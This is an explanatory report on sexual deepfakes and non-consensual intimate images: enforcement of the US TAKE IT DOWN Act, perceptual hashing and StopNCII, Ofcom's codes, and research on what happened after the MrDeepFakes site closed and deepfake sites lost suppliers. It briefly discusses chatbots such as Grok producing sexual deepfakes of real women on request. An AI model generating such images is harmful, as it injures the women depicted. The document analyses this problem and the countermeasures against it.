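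According to the same alert, only the platform can take the image down. The FTC can investigate and seek a penalty, but the Act sets no deadline for either. A 2022 federal law may let the woman sue the man who posted the picture, but the Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether that law covers fakes.

### Enforcement since 19 May 2026

In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Reddit, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and the dating companies Match Group and Bumble. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* contained largely the same advice as its business guidance and no accusations of violations. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened its complaint portal and announced that enforcement had begun.

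The next day the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that run nudification services. According to the FTC (2026), the companies appeared to be breaking the law because they gave people no way to request the removal of images on their sites. The agency told them to comply immediately and to contact it within 48 hours.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the FTC has brought a case against a platform for failing to meet its removal duty. In late September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still explaining how to complain. Six months is not long for a federal investigation, so the lack of a case is weak evidence of whether platforms are complying.

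Prosecutors have moved faster with the criminal part of the Act. According to ZwillGen, the Justice Department announced a case in June 2026 in which it seized the domain names of websites accused of publishing AI-generated NCII. In September a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison for crimes involving real and AI-generated images and threats of violence against numerous victims (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Since the Act allows at most two or three years for a single publication offence, most of the sentence presumably came from other charges or from adding several counts together.

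Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* comes closest to a compliance audit. Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline, it had found a way to report a sexual deepfake on all of them except Apple's App Store, which offered only a general "pornography" option for reporting an app. Indicator found no link that worked without logging in for five of the 16, although two of those companies said they would let people without accounts submit reports from 19 May.

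Some of the forms were still hard to use. Bluesky put deepfakes under "Adult content" and required an account. Snapchat's in-app menu had no option for fakes. Indicator also cites a review by Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, who found that adverts for paid removal services can push the official forms down the search results.

Indicator tested whether the forms existed, but not whether anyone acted on reports submitted through them. X already had a form in 2024, when it removed none of the images that researchers reported as non-consensual nudity. Repeating that experiment now would show whether the threat of a federal penalty has made a difference.

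The Act has less influence over sites whose operators never intended to cooperate. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one sexual deepfake site that appears to honour neither copyright notices nor TAKE IT DOWN requests and to have no formal removal process. 4chan publishes instructions for both kinds of request, though the paper calls getting content removed there "tricky".

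### Objections and replies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the removal duty before the Act passed. So did the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image-based abuse and has long supported making such abuse a crime.

Critics worry first about dishonest takedown requests. Miers points out that someone who impersonates a victim faces no penalty under the Act. Goldman expects campaigners against pornography to send automated requests in bulk, and expects platforms to honour many of them without checking. Branum (2025), writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argues in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* that abusive requests would also damage the law's credibility as a remedy for victims.

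The sponsors' answer to the risk of false requests is partly in the law's text, which lets only the person depicted or an authorised representative make a request and requires a signature. Victims' advocates have good reason to resist more paperwork, since complicated forms already discourage people from reporting. Branum shares that concern and wants platforms to accept requests from people without accounts. Still, asking senders to declare under penalty of perjury that they are the person depicted, or have that person's permission, would add only one sentence to the form. That would be little extra work for an honest victim, and it could deter some false requests.

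Over-removal can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, the fines and the immunity create a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. She fears for trans people, sex workers who publish consensual material, and political speech that the government dislikes. Miers adds that platforms could remove educational posts about bodies and surgery, because they already remove lawful LGBTQ material too readily.

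Supporters think the greater danger is leaving the images up. Their argument has force, because a wrongly deleted post can usually be restored, whereas a sexual deepfake may reach the victim's family or employer within hours. In a statement about Grok carried by the news site Techyes, María Elvira Salazar, who led the House bill with Madeleine Dean, said the law was "crystal clear" and urged X to take all such content down at once. Salazar also said the law made it illegal to create the images, but the Act's ban covers only publishing them or threatening to do so.

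This favours removing the image first, but it does not justify denying the poster an appeal afterwards. An appeal like the EU's would leave the 48-hour limit intact. The critics base their predictions of how often over-removal will occur on the DMCA's history and on the incentives. Their predictions are plausible, but they do not yet have figures for removals under the new Act.

The argument that the law will be enforced selectively is more about the current government than about the takedown procedure. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would "use that bill for myself too". Miers predicted that the FTC would spare X, whose owner Elon Musk was close to Trump, and pursue smaller sites that serve LGBTQ users. Pfefferkorn also expects political connections to affect enforcement.

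The FTC did include X among the companies it wrote to. Dean, a Democrat, publicly pressed the attorney general and the FTC chairman to act over Grok, so at least one sponsor wants the law applied to X. But sending a reminder letter takes an agency almost no effort, and there are no platform cases to compare, so the prediction can't be confirmed or refuted yet. Letting victims sue would make enforcement depend less on the FTC's priorities, but platforms would face many more lawsuits and might delete content even more readily.

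A messaging company that uses end-to-end encryption cannot read what its users send, so it cannot inspect a reported picture on its servers or search other people's chats for copies. The Act exempts email but not private messages, and the FTC lists messaging among the services the Act covers. Miers fears that companies will weaken encryption to prove that they made "reasonable efforts".

A blanket exemption for messaging would leave out the channel that perpetrators in the Australian interviews used most. The Act's wording also gives encrypted services some leeway, because it requires only reasonable efforts to find known copies and applies to images "published" on the platform. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court might not regard a message to one person as publishing, although one federal court has treated Twitter's direct messages as published in another context. If courts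 adopt the narrower meaning, the removal duty would largely not apply to encrypted one-to-one chats, and victims would have little help there.

### Chatbots and image generators

The word "published" matters just as much for AI. If a man asks a chatbot for a sexual deepfake of a colleague and the chatbot shows it only to him, it is doubtful that anyone has published it. If he posts it on a social network, the network has to remove it on request, but it is much less clear that the chatbot's operator has to do anything.

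A general-purpose chatbot does not obviously meet the Act's first test, because its main function is to answer requests, not to provide a forum where users post for each other. The second test is met only if NCII is part of the service's regular business. An operator could reasonably argue that its chatbot fails this test if it forbids such images and blocks most of them. That argument would be weaker if the operator knowingly let its model make them every day, especially since the test includes the broad phrase "make available".

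The FTC's guidance for businesses covers images made with AI but does not mention chatbots or image generators. However, in its template for warning letters to nudification services, the FTC (2026) says it has "reason to believe" that each recipient is a covered platform. Sexual deepfakes are these services' whole business, so they fit the second test far better than a general-purpose chatbot does. The FTC does not specify in the template which test it applied, and it says the letter is not a formal finding. The template also refers to images "appearing on the platform", which leaves open whether an image shown to a single customer counts.

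Lawyers differ on whether the law covers generative AI tools. Miers thinks it likely does if the tools create and display intimate images at a user's direction. Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained* focuses more on what users can do with the images, such as storing or sharing them. Radzat-Lockwood, writing for a law review's website, argues that xAI must remove sexual deepfakes once someone reports them. That argument is easiest to accept for Grok's public replies on X, because anyone there can see and report the picture.

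Traverse Legal's approach fits the Act best. An AI company's public gallery of users' pictures looks like a forum for user-generated content. Under Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan's reading, the removal duty would then cover the gallery even if it did not cover the rest of the company's business. The duty probably does not apply to a picture that stays in one user's private chat, unless the service trades in such images.

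Even if a court extended the duty to private chats, the duty would rarely help the person depicted, because she normally cannot see another customer's account and so cannot tell the operator what to remove. If she managed to report the picture, the Act would not require the operator to refuse the customer's request for another one.

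## Finding copies of a removed image

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require platforms to stop people from reposting a removed image. Since 30 September 2026, the United Kingdom's online safety regulator has gone further by expecting many services to compare uploads with a list of known intimate images.

### How a perceptual hash works

PDQ, a perceptual hashing method that Facebook published in 2019, turns any picture into a string of 256 ones and zeros. The software discards the colour and shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares, each showing the average brightness of the area it covers. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, a calculation that describes the grid as a sum of broad and fine wave patterns. PDQ keeps 256 of the broadest patterns and finds their median strength. Each pattern stronger than the median becomes a 1, and the rest become 0s.

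Resizing or recompressing a picture mostly changes its fine detail, which PDQ discards. A few patterns that were close to the median may cross it, which flips their bits in the hash. To compare two pictures, a computer counts the positions where their hashes differ. The strings 10110010 and 10010011, for example, differ in two places. PDQ's specification, quoted in the pkg.go.dev documentation for a version of the software, recommends declaring a match when two hashes differ in 31 bits or fewer.

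Suppose a site deletes a sexual deepfake and keeps its PDQ hash. Someone who saved the picture posts a recompressed copy, whose hash differs from the stored one in 18 bits. That is within the limit for a match, so the site can block the copy. The man who made the picture then generates another of the same woman in a different pose and room. The new picture's hash differs from the stored one in about 128 bits, which is half of them and as many as for an unrelated picture. The site finds no match, even though anyone who knows the woman would recognise her, because PDQ records where a picture is light and dark and nothing about who is in it.

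Matches almost never happen by pure chance. If each bit were a coin toss, unrelated hashes would differ in 128 bits on average with a standard deviation of 8, so the limit of 31 is about 12 standard deviations below the average. Real pictures are less random. Two frames from the same photo shoot, or two fakes built on one photograph, can have nearly the same layout. Very plain pictures give unreliable hashes, which the PDQ specification recommends discarding.

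A site can raise the limit to catch more heavily altered copies, but it will also flag more innocent pictures. Engineers call this a trade-off between recall (the share of real copies the system finds) and precision (the share of its matches that are correct).

### Submitting a hash without the picture

A woman who wants an intimate image blocked may be unwilling to send it to a stranger first. StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL launched for adults in December 2021, is designed so that she doesn't have to. She selects the picture on her phone or computer and answers a few questions, including whether she is the person in it and whether it shows nudity. According to SWGfL, her device then calculates the hash and sends only the hash. StopNCII passes it to participating companies, which compare it with what their users post and decide whether any match breaks their rules.

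A woman can hash a picture before anyone has posted it, which makes the service useful if someone is threatening to post it. But she needs the file, so she can't use the service if she has only heard that a deepfake of her exists.

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs a similar service, Take It Down, for images of people under 18. It predates the TAKE IT DOWN Act. According to the Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study*, enrolled companies check their services against its list. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the helpline Childline run a separate service for children, described in the IWF's *Report Remove*. The IWF assesses a picture before creating a hash, according to its *All-time hash data*.

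| Service | Whose images | Who views the image before it is listed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| StopNCII | Adults | Nobody | 2 million images by November 2025 |
| Take It Down | People under 18 in the image | Nobody | More than 166,000 hashes received in 2024 |
| Report Remove | Under-18s in the UK | The IWF | Feeds an IWF list of 3.2 million hashes from all sources |

StopNCII's list nearly doubled in the year to November 2025, and the service had handled more than 785,000 cases by then, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). It had 15 partner platforms in autumn 2025, including the subscription site OnlyFans and Microsoft's search engine Bing. Bluesky was one of the last to join that year. SWGfL did not name X, Telegram or Discord among the partners when the list reached one million images, around the end of 2024.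 Some may have joined since, because British regulation now gives them a reason to.

The number of images on StopNCII's list is a poor measure of how many the service has stopped. By August 2025, the list held about 1.85 million hashes, and partners had confirmed 37,772 matches. Even if every match involved a different image, that is only 2% of the list. Many people probably submit pictures as a precaution, and those pictures are never posted. Others may have appeared on sites that don't take part. The match total may also be too low, since Microsoft alone reported acting on 268,899 images in Bing's search results by August 2024. The figures can't simply be added together, because search results and blocked uploads are different things.

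Keeping the picture private also makes the list harder to improve. Companies use different kinds of hash, and a hash of one kind cannot be compared with a hash of another. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes a project to solve this problem, in which NCMEC and the child protection group Thorn made new hashes of more than 220,000 known abuse videos in formats that Google and Meta could use. This was possible because NCMEC had access to the videos. StopNCII has no copies of the pictures, so if a better method replaced PDQ, people would presumably have to submit their images again.

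### What Ofcom now expects

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. It announced in May 2026 that it would add hash matching for intimate images to its codes of practice, ahead of other measures it had proposed at the same time. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) and a parallel text for search engines apply the measure to:

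- services at high risk of intimate image abuse that mainly host pornography, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK
- large services at medium or high risk
- large general search engines, whatever their risk

These services should check the pictures and videos they already hold within a reasonable time, and check new ones before UK users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. Gfycat failed to do either after its 2018 ban. When a service discovers an intimate image missing from its database, it should also take reasonable steps to have the image's hash added. The law firm Wiggin's *Illegal Content* notes that a company may use its own database only if it is at least as good as an outside one. Ofcom recommends StopNCII.

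The code recommends matching, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory memorandum* (2026) says a company may use another method if it can show that the method meets the same legal duties. A company that follows the code counts as having met those duties, which gives most companies a strong reason to choose matching.

Ofcom estimated that maintaining a matching system costs between £5,000 and £88,000 a year. OnlyFans needed about 80 hours of engineering time to connect to StopNCII, and four or five hours a month after that. These costs are trivial for a large platform but could matter to a small file-sharing site, and Ofcom chose not to exempt small firms at high risk.

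Ofcom sets no maximum error rate for image matching. It leaves each company to balance precision against recall, record its reasons and review the balance every six months. It also asks for human review of an "appropriate proportion" of matches. Under Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026), that proportion should usually rise if the company sets its system to catch more copies or relies on unverified hashes. Staff should also look at reported images the system failed to detect, since wrong matches are only one of the two kinds of error.

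Unverified hashes drew the most criticism during the consultation. The Open Rights Group (2025), a British digital rights organisation, warned of a high risk of abuse because StopNCII does not check what the images show. Someone could submit a lawful photograph, such as an embarrassing news picture of a politician, and try to have it removed from many sites at once. Ofcom says a company must treat the first match with an unverified hash only as grounds for suspicion and review the picture. If the picture is harmless and its hash exactly matches the one on the list, the company should try to have that hash removed. This should stop most crude attempts. SWGfL says it has no evidence of malicious submissions, but it cannot see the pictures and would have to learn of any abuse from its partners.

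The measure covers only content that users communicate publicly, so it could apply to public channels on a messaging app but not to private chats. Ofcom nevertheless named instant messaging, along with pornography, as a focus of its enforcement work.

According to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services by 26 October 2026 and begun investigating two pornography services that it declined to name. Several services were connecting to StopNCII, and several others had blocked visitors from the UK. Blocking keeps British users from seeing the images but leaves them online for everyone else. A British woman whose picture is on such a site may find it harder to check whether it is still there.

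In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, survivors objected that women still have to search the internet for pictures of themselves. Ofcom's Jess Smith replied that under the new measure "you need to report it once". That is an improvement for a woman who has the file and whose abuser keeps reposting it on sites that use the list, but it does not help her find the picture in the first place.

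### Why a generator cannot rely on matching

Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes* notes that hash matching has difficulty with new synthetic variants. It is still useful to platforms, because people often repost old images. But a generator's images are all new, so a company could check every output against the 2 million images on StopNCII's list and still deliver almost every sexual deepfake its users requested.

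Checking the photograph that the user uploads would catch little more, because users usually upload an ordinary picture from a social media profile, and StopNCII lists intimate images. A woman would have to hash every picture of herself that anyone might use, including those her friends had taken, and a new photograph would still not match.

Hashes could still help after a safeguard has failed. If an operator discovers that a user made sexual deepfakes, and it has kept the files or their hashes, it could add the hashes to a shared list so that platforms can block copies. This would help women who know about a fake but do not have a copy of it. But the operator would need to keep some record of what its customers make, and the list would not affect copies already circulating in private.

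To stop a new image, the operator needs software that responds to what the picture shows. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces a scale of image comparison methods, from exact file matching through PDQ to machine learning. Methods nearer the machine-learning end find more altered or related images but need more computing power. A generator could use this kind of content-based software to recognise particular people or detect sexual content, and could combine either with a register of people who have refused consent.

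Face recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person should give similar lists even if the pose and background differ. It therefore finds the resemblance that PDQ misses. However, it can only identify people whose faces are already in a database, and a larger database produces more mistakes. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and the errors are independent, someone who is not in a database of a million faces has a 63% chance of matching at least one of them.

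Face data is also more sensitive than an image hash, because someone who steals a face template may be able to find the person it describes in any picture, whereas a stolen PDQ hash helps them look only for copies of one picture. To use a face database, the operator would have to scan the faces of everyone whose photograph its customers upload, including people who have never heard of the service.

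A classifier, a model that sorts images into categories, can detect nudity in an image it has not processed before. It needs no database of victims, so it intrudes less on privacy, although the operator still has to examine what its customers make. In a 16 November 2026 update to its *Statement* (2025) on additional safety measures, Ofcom recommended that certain services use technology that detects previously unidentified child sexual abuse images. It plans to consult in spring 2027 on using such technology for a broader range of harms.

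Sexual images of adults are a harder case because an image doesn't show whether the person consented. On a platform that allows pornography, a classifier would flag many lawful pictures along with the deepfakes. If a generator refuses to make any sexual images of real people, the classifier only has to detect whether the result is sexual, and most of the remaining errors involve borderline pictures, such as swimwear or medical images.

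People who do not consent to sexual deepfakes could enrol their faces in a register, and generators would refuse to make sexual images of anyone on it. This resembles StopNCII, but it would protect a person from future pictures as well as existing ones. The register would have all the errors of face recognition, and every generator would need access to it. The organisation running it would have to verify each applicant's identity, or people could enrol someone else's face without permission. StopNCII avoids such checks so that victims can act quickly and privately.

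A register of refusals also sets the wrong default. Almost nobody has agreed to appear in a sexual deepfake, but a generator that relied on the register would allow deepfakes of anyone who had not enrolled. Women who had never heard of the register would be the least protected, and many victims do not learn of the risk until they discover that an image of them exists.

A service that wants to allow some sexual images of real people could ask for consent instead. A customer who wanted such pictures of herself would take a live selfie, and the operator would compare it with the photograph she uploaded. The operator would make one comparison instead of a million, so at the error rate assumed above, a stranger's photograph would pass about once in a million attempts. Only customers who asked for these pictures would have to hand over face data, and a woman who had never used the service would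 be protected without having to do anything.

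## What happened when sites closed or lost their suppliers

Removal duties and hash lists do little against a site that exists to show sexual deepfakes and ignores complaints. Campaigners and prosecutors have tried to close such sites or persuade their suppliers to withdraw service. MrDeepFakes, the largest of these sites, closed in May 2025 after losing a supplier. Researchers could then check whether the activity stopped or moved elsewhere.

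### The rise and closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes opened in February 2018, eight days after Reddit closed its deepfakes forum. It combined a video site with a forum where members swapped technical advice and commissioned videos from one another. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) found that MrDeepFakes averaged about 725 posts a month from January 2020 to August 2021, 9.5% of the activity on Reddit's forum in January 2018.

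This is some evidence that Reddit's ban reduced activity as well as moving it to other sites. But January 2018 was the Reddit forum's busiest month, when the press had just discovered it, so almost any later period would show less activity. The count also leaves out videos, which were the main purpose of MrDeepFakes.

MrDeepFakes grew quickly from 2021. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that in November 2023 the site had nearly 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views. Only 1,880 accounts had uploaded them. Public requests for videos had more than tripled since 2021, and the average price in the threads that mentioned one was $87.50. By July 2024 the site was one of the 10,000 most popular in the world.

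The earlier bans probably helped MrDeepFakes dominate. In the forum discussions that Timmerman and colleagues read, many members saw it as the only place left to learn, because mainstream sites had banned them. Newcomers also came from other sites. Of 30 deepfake tutorials on YouTube, 17 linked to face-swap programs whose pages on the code-sharing site GitHub directed readers to MrDeepFakes for help.

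MrDeepFakes banned videos of anyone except celebrities, meaning people with at least 100,000 followers on most social networks, but it enforced the ban poorly. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 271 fell far short of that threshold. For 29 of them, the researchers found no online presence.

On 5 May 2025, the site's operators replaced its homepage with a notice. It read, "A critical service provider has terminated service permanently," according to NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The operators did not name the provider, but wrote that data loss had made it impossible to continue and that the site would not relaunch. The House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, but nobody has confirmed that the vote influenced the provider. The operators may also have had other reasons for not rebuilding.

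### Where the activity went

Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined whether deepfake activity moved to other sites. They followed 4chan and two sites they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. All three host sexual deepfakes alongside other pornography. The data cover 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. They treated the House vote on 28 April and the closure on 5 May as one event, with 23 weeks of data after it.

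Posts might have risen in those weeks anyway, so the researchers used a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of comparison groups, to estimate what would otherwise have happened. For each deepfake section, they found the mixture of the same site's other pornographic sections that had best matched the deepfake section's weekly totals before the event, and used that mixture's later totals as the expected level. For example, if the best match was 60% of one section and 40% of another, and those sections received 1,000 and 500 posts in a later week, the expected figure would be 800. A deepfake section with 1,100 posts that week would be 300 above it.

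To check whether such a gap was unusual, they repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if the event had affected that section instead. They then ranked the sections by how far each had moved from its expected level after the event, relative to how closely it had matched that level before. The p-value is the rank divided by the number of sections, so a low value means that few comparison sections moved as much.

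| Section | Weekly measure | Average gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
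| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

The gap on Website A equals about half of that section's average weekly posts over the study. On 4chan it is about a third, and in Website B's "AI-generated" category it is a little over a tenth. Website B's other two categories did not change significantly.

Of the increases, 4chan's has the weakest statistical support. Its p-value was 0.100, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 but is the lowest the test could produce with only ten sections to rank. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted the result as significant for that reason. An outage had also taken 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the event, so its users were still returning when the comparison began.

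The timing on Website A is a bigger problem for the displacement explanation. Posts there began to rise above the expected level in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed, when its users had no obvious need for a replacement. The researchers reran the analysis with the event starting on 16 March, Britain's deadline for sites to assess their risk of illegal content. The average gap between actual and expected posts barely changed, at 763 a week, and the expected level matched the preceding weeks much more closely. They take this as a sign that the increase is robust, and suggest that users may have anticipated the new laws.

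Website A also seems to have gained more contributors than MrDeepFakes could have supplied. It had an extra 111 newly active contributors a week, or more than 2,500 over 23 weeks, but only 1,880 accounts had uploaded videos to MrDeepFakes by late 2023. The comparison is rough. Contributors who returned after two months without posting counted as newly active, so the same person could count twice, and some MrDeepFakes members who had never uploaded a video may have started posting elsewhere. Still, many of the contributors were probably new to sexual deepfakes or already active on other sites.

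Better tools could explain some of the increase. AI image and video generators improved during 2025, and a comparison with a mixture of ordinary pornography sections would not account for that. On Website B, only the "AI-generated" category grew significantly, and pictures in it need not show a real person. If many MrDeepFakes users had moved there, "Fakes" or "Celebrities" would probably have grown too, unless those users had started labelling their posts differently. On 4chan, most requests seemed to be for images of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates, whereas MrDeepFakes mostly showed famous women.

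The 4chan figure is a better measure of demand for sexual deepfakes than of how many were made. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the board, 86.1% were requests for a sexual deepfake. On a different 4chan board, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found in *It Takes a Forum* that only 62 of 17,702 requests for images received one in reply. Other 4chan users do make such images, as Cui and colleagues' collection showed.

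The study ended on 30 September 2025, more than seven months before platforms had to comply with the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty. It therefore covers what happened after one large site closed and Congress signalled that a law was coming, but not how enforced takedown affects these sites. The closure and the signal from Congress came too close together for the researchers to separate their effects.

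The study gives good reason to doubt that closing MrDeepFakes suppressed sexual deepfakes overall, because activity did not fall significantly in any of the sections measured. It is weaker evidence that the closure caused the growth elsewhere. The study also counted posts and contributors, not viewers. MrDeepFakes was popular and anyone could find it, so its closure may have reduced the audience for sexual deepfakes even as people posted more of them elsewhere.

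### What other bans achieved

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research on earlier bans showing that activity and abusive language declined on Reddit after it banned hateful forums in 2015, and on Twitter after it removed prominent accounts. Other studies they cite found that members of banned communities stayed active on new sites, often ones that outsiders rarely visited. A ban can therefore reduce abuse on one platform without reducing the total across the internet, and a researcher who measures only that platform would count the ban as a success.

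The history of MrDeepFakes is similarly mixed. After Reddit's ban, the replacement forum was quiet for several years, which spared some people from appearing in videos during that time. But the ban did not remove the demand, and the community grew when interest in deepfakes rose again.

American laws against sex trafficking offer a closer parallel to the 2025 events, because there too a law passed and major sites closed at about the same time, and the market recovered elsewhere. In 2018, two large sites for sex advertisements stopped operating two weeks after Congress passed a pair of bills known as FOSTA and SESTA. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's summary of their study, Zeng, Danaher and Smith found that advertisements and visitors increased within months on offshore sites beyond the reach of American law. They found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against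 women.

Tools for making deepfakes, like the images themselves, can move to other sites. Medeiros and colleagues observed a brief rise in mentions of these tools on 4chan about two months after a model-sharing site banned AI models of real people. They call this possible displacement, but their data begin after the ban, so they can't compare the rise with earlier levels.

### Pressure on suppliers

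If closing one site leaves others to take its place, it may be more effective to act on companies that many sites use. Ding and colleagues identify eleven technologies that sexual deepfakes depend on and group them by role:

- **Creation:** training datasets, AI models, and the apps or sites through which people use the models
- **Distribution:** platforms and private channels where people share the images
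- **Discovery:** deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores
- **Infrastructure:** developer platforms, which host code and models, and critical service providers, such as web hosts and sign-in services
- **Payment:** card networks and other payment processors

A supplier has less influence over a site that can manage without it. An app store can remove a service from millions of phones, but the service's website may keep working. In a January 2026 report cited by Ding and colleagues, the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make a woman appear naked or in very little clothing. People had downloaded them 705 million times, though that figure does not show how many used them for sexual deepfakes. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage, so they were able to act but had either missed the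 apps or left them up.

Search engines mostly affect how many new people find these sites. In an audit of three searches for nudification tools on Google, Yahoo and Bing, every search returned at least one such service in the first 20 results. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked the three companies to steer users away from these results and to show warnings. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro doubt that making sites harder to find would deter many people, because illegal markets on the dark web have grown despite being difficult to reach. But those markets attract determined buyers, and some people who make sexual deepfakes are much more casual. One Australian perpetrator said he had found his tool by Googling it. A few extra obstacles might stop such people.

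Advertising also brings in casual users. The research firm Graphika counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 nudification services in September 2023. The services advertised on large social networks, and journalists later found thousands of their adverts on Instagram. Meta has sued the company behind one group of these services. But a service that loses its adverts can pay its customers to recruit others. According to USENIX, an association of computing researchers, some services offer commissions of up to 50%. Medeiros and colleagues found promotions for 54 services on Reddit, many with referral links.

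Losing hosting is worse for a site than losing a sign-in button, because a site cannot stay online unless someone runs its servers. Indicator's 2025 audit of 85 nudification sites found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery, which makes pages load faster, for 62 of them. Google's sign-in button appeared on 53. Losing the button is only an inconvenience, since a site can ask users to register by email. If Amazon and Cloudflare both withdrew, most of the 85 sites would have to find new providers, and some might not survive the move.

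The surviving sites could be harder to close next time. Website A in the displacement study already runs several copies, and its records show that it has used various registrars and often changed network provider. It also appears to be based in Belize. Such a site may lose a supplier without its users noticing, whereas MrDeepFakes apparently depended on one provider for data it could not replace.

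New nudification sites are also easy to open. According to USENIX, some services let other people build sites on top of them, so someone whose site closes may not need to develop any software to start again. If many sites depend on a few of these services, closing one might disable many sites at once, but investigators would first have to discover which services the sites use. Ding and colleagues note that nudification sites seldom name the models behind them.

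Payment companies can reduce a seller's income even if they can't take the site offline. In 2025, the state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay, complaining that sellers displayed some of these companies' logos on their pages. Indicator estimated that nudification sites were earning more than $36 million a year. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro are sceptical of such restrictions because earlier research found that sellers cut off by mainstream companies turned to cryptocurrency or less reputable advertising networks. Some customers would presumably give up rather than buy cryptocurrency. Payment restrictions don't affect people who make the images free for strangers on 4chan.

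### The domain seizures of 2026

Governments can also take away a site's address. In June 2026, American authorities seized two domain names that led to identical copies of a site showing fake sexual images of famous women. It was the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on the site, and 4 million views a month, as reported in TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

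The seizure did not need the cooperation of the site's owner or host. Browsers find a site by looking up the numerical address of the server behind its domain name. For each domain ending, one company, called a registry, keeps the master list of names. The registry for ".com" is the American company Verisign. The U.S. District Court's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2026) ordered Verisign to point both names to government servers and to block any transfer or change. Visitors would then see a notice from law enforcement.

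This works even if the owner hides behind a privacy service, as this one did. But it leaves the files on the original server, and the owner can connect them to a new domain name, perhaps with an ending that a foreign registry controls. That can happen quickly. In a malware case described by the Justice Department (2025), the government seized two domains on 19 May 2025, the operators told their customers about three replacements the next day, and the government seized those a day later. The operators of a deepfake site would have more trouble telling casual visitors the new address, especially if search engines didn't list it.

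The deepfake site's main domain dated from 2007, a decade before AI deepfakes, but someone registered a second domain on 14 May 2025, nine days after MrDeepFakes closed. The affidavit supporting the U.S. District Court warrant doesn't explain why. The operators may have wanted a spare address or hoped to attract former MrDeepFakes visitors.

The investigation led to an arrest as well as the seizure. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who passed evidence to France, where police arrested a man in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. TechSpot reported that French authorities accuse him of being an administrator of the site. An arrest can make a replacement much less likely because it removes someone who has the files and knows how to run the site, but any other administrators who remain free and have copies could still reopen it.

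In September 2026, New York prosecutors seized the domains of 12 more sites under a court order (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The sites depicted about 1,200 people. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) describes them as celebrity deepfake sites, so both operations mainly helped public figures. Prosecutors have no comparable domain to seize when classmates or colleagues share fakes of women in private groups.

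### Could suppliers cut off a general-purpose AI company?

A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot uses many of the same suppliers, because it needs servers, a domain name and a way to charge subscribers, and usually wants to be in the app stores. When Ding and colleagues applied their map to Grok, they found that app stores distributed it and that payment processors became involved once X limited some of Grok's image-making to paying subscribers. People who did not pay could still use Grok in other ways.

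These suppliers have far more to lose by dropping a general-purpose service than by dropping a nudification service. When Amazon stops hosting a nudification site, it loses a small customer and inconveniences few people with a lawful purpose. If a cloud company stopped hosting a popular chatbot, it would lose a very large customer and interrupt the work of people who never asked for a sexual image. The AI company would know this, so it would have little reason to believe a threat to cut it off completely, except perhaps after an extreme and continuing failure.

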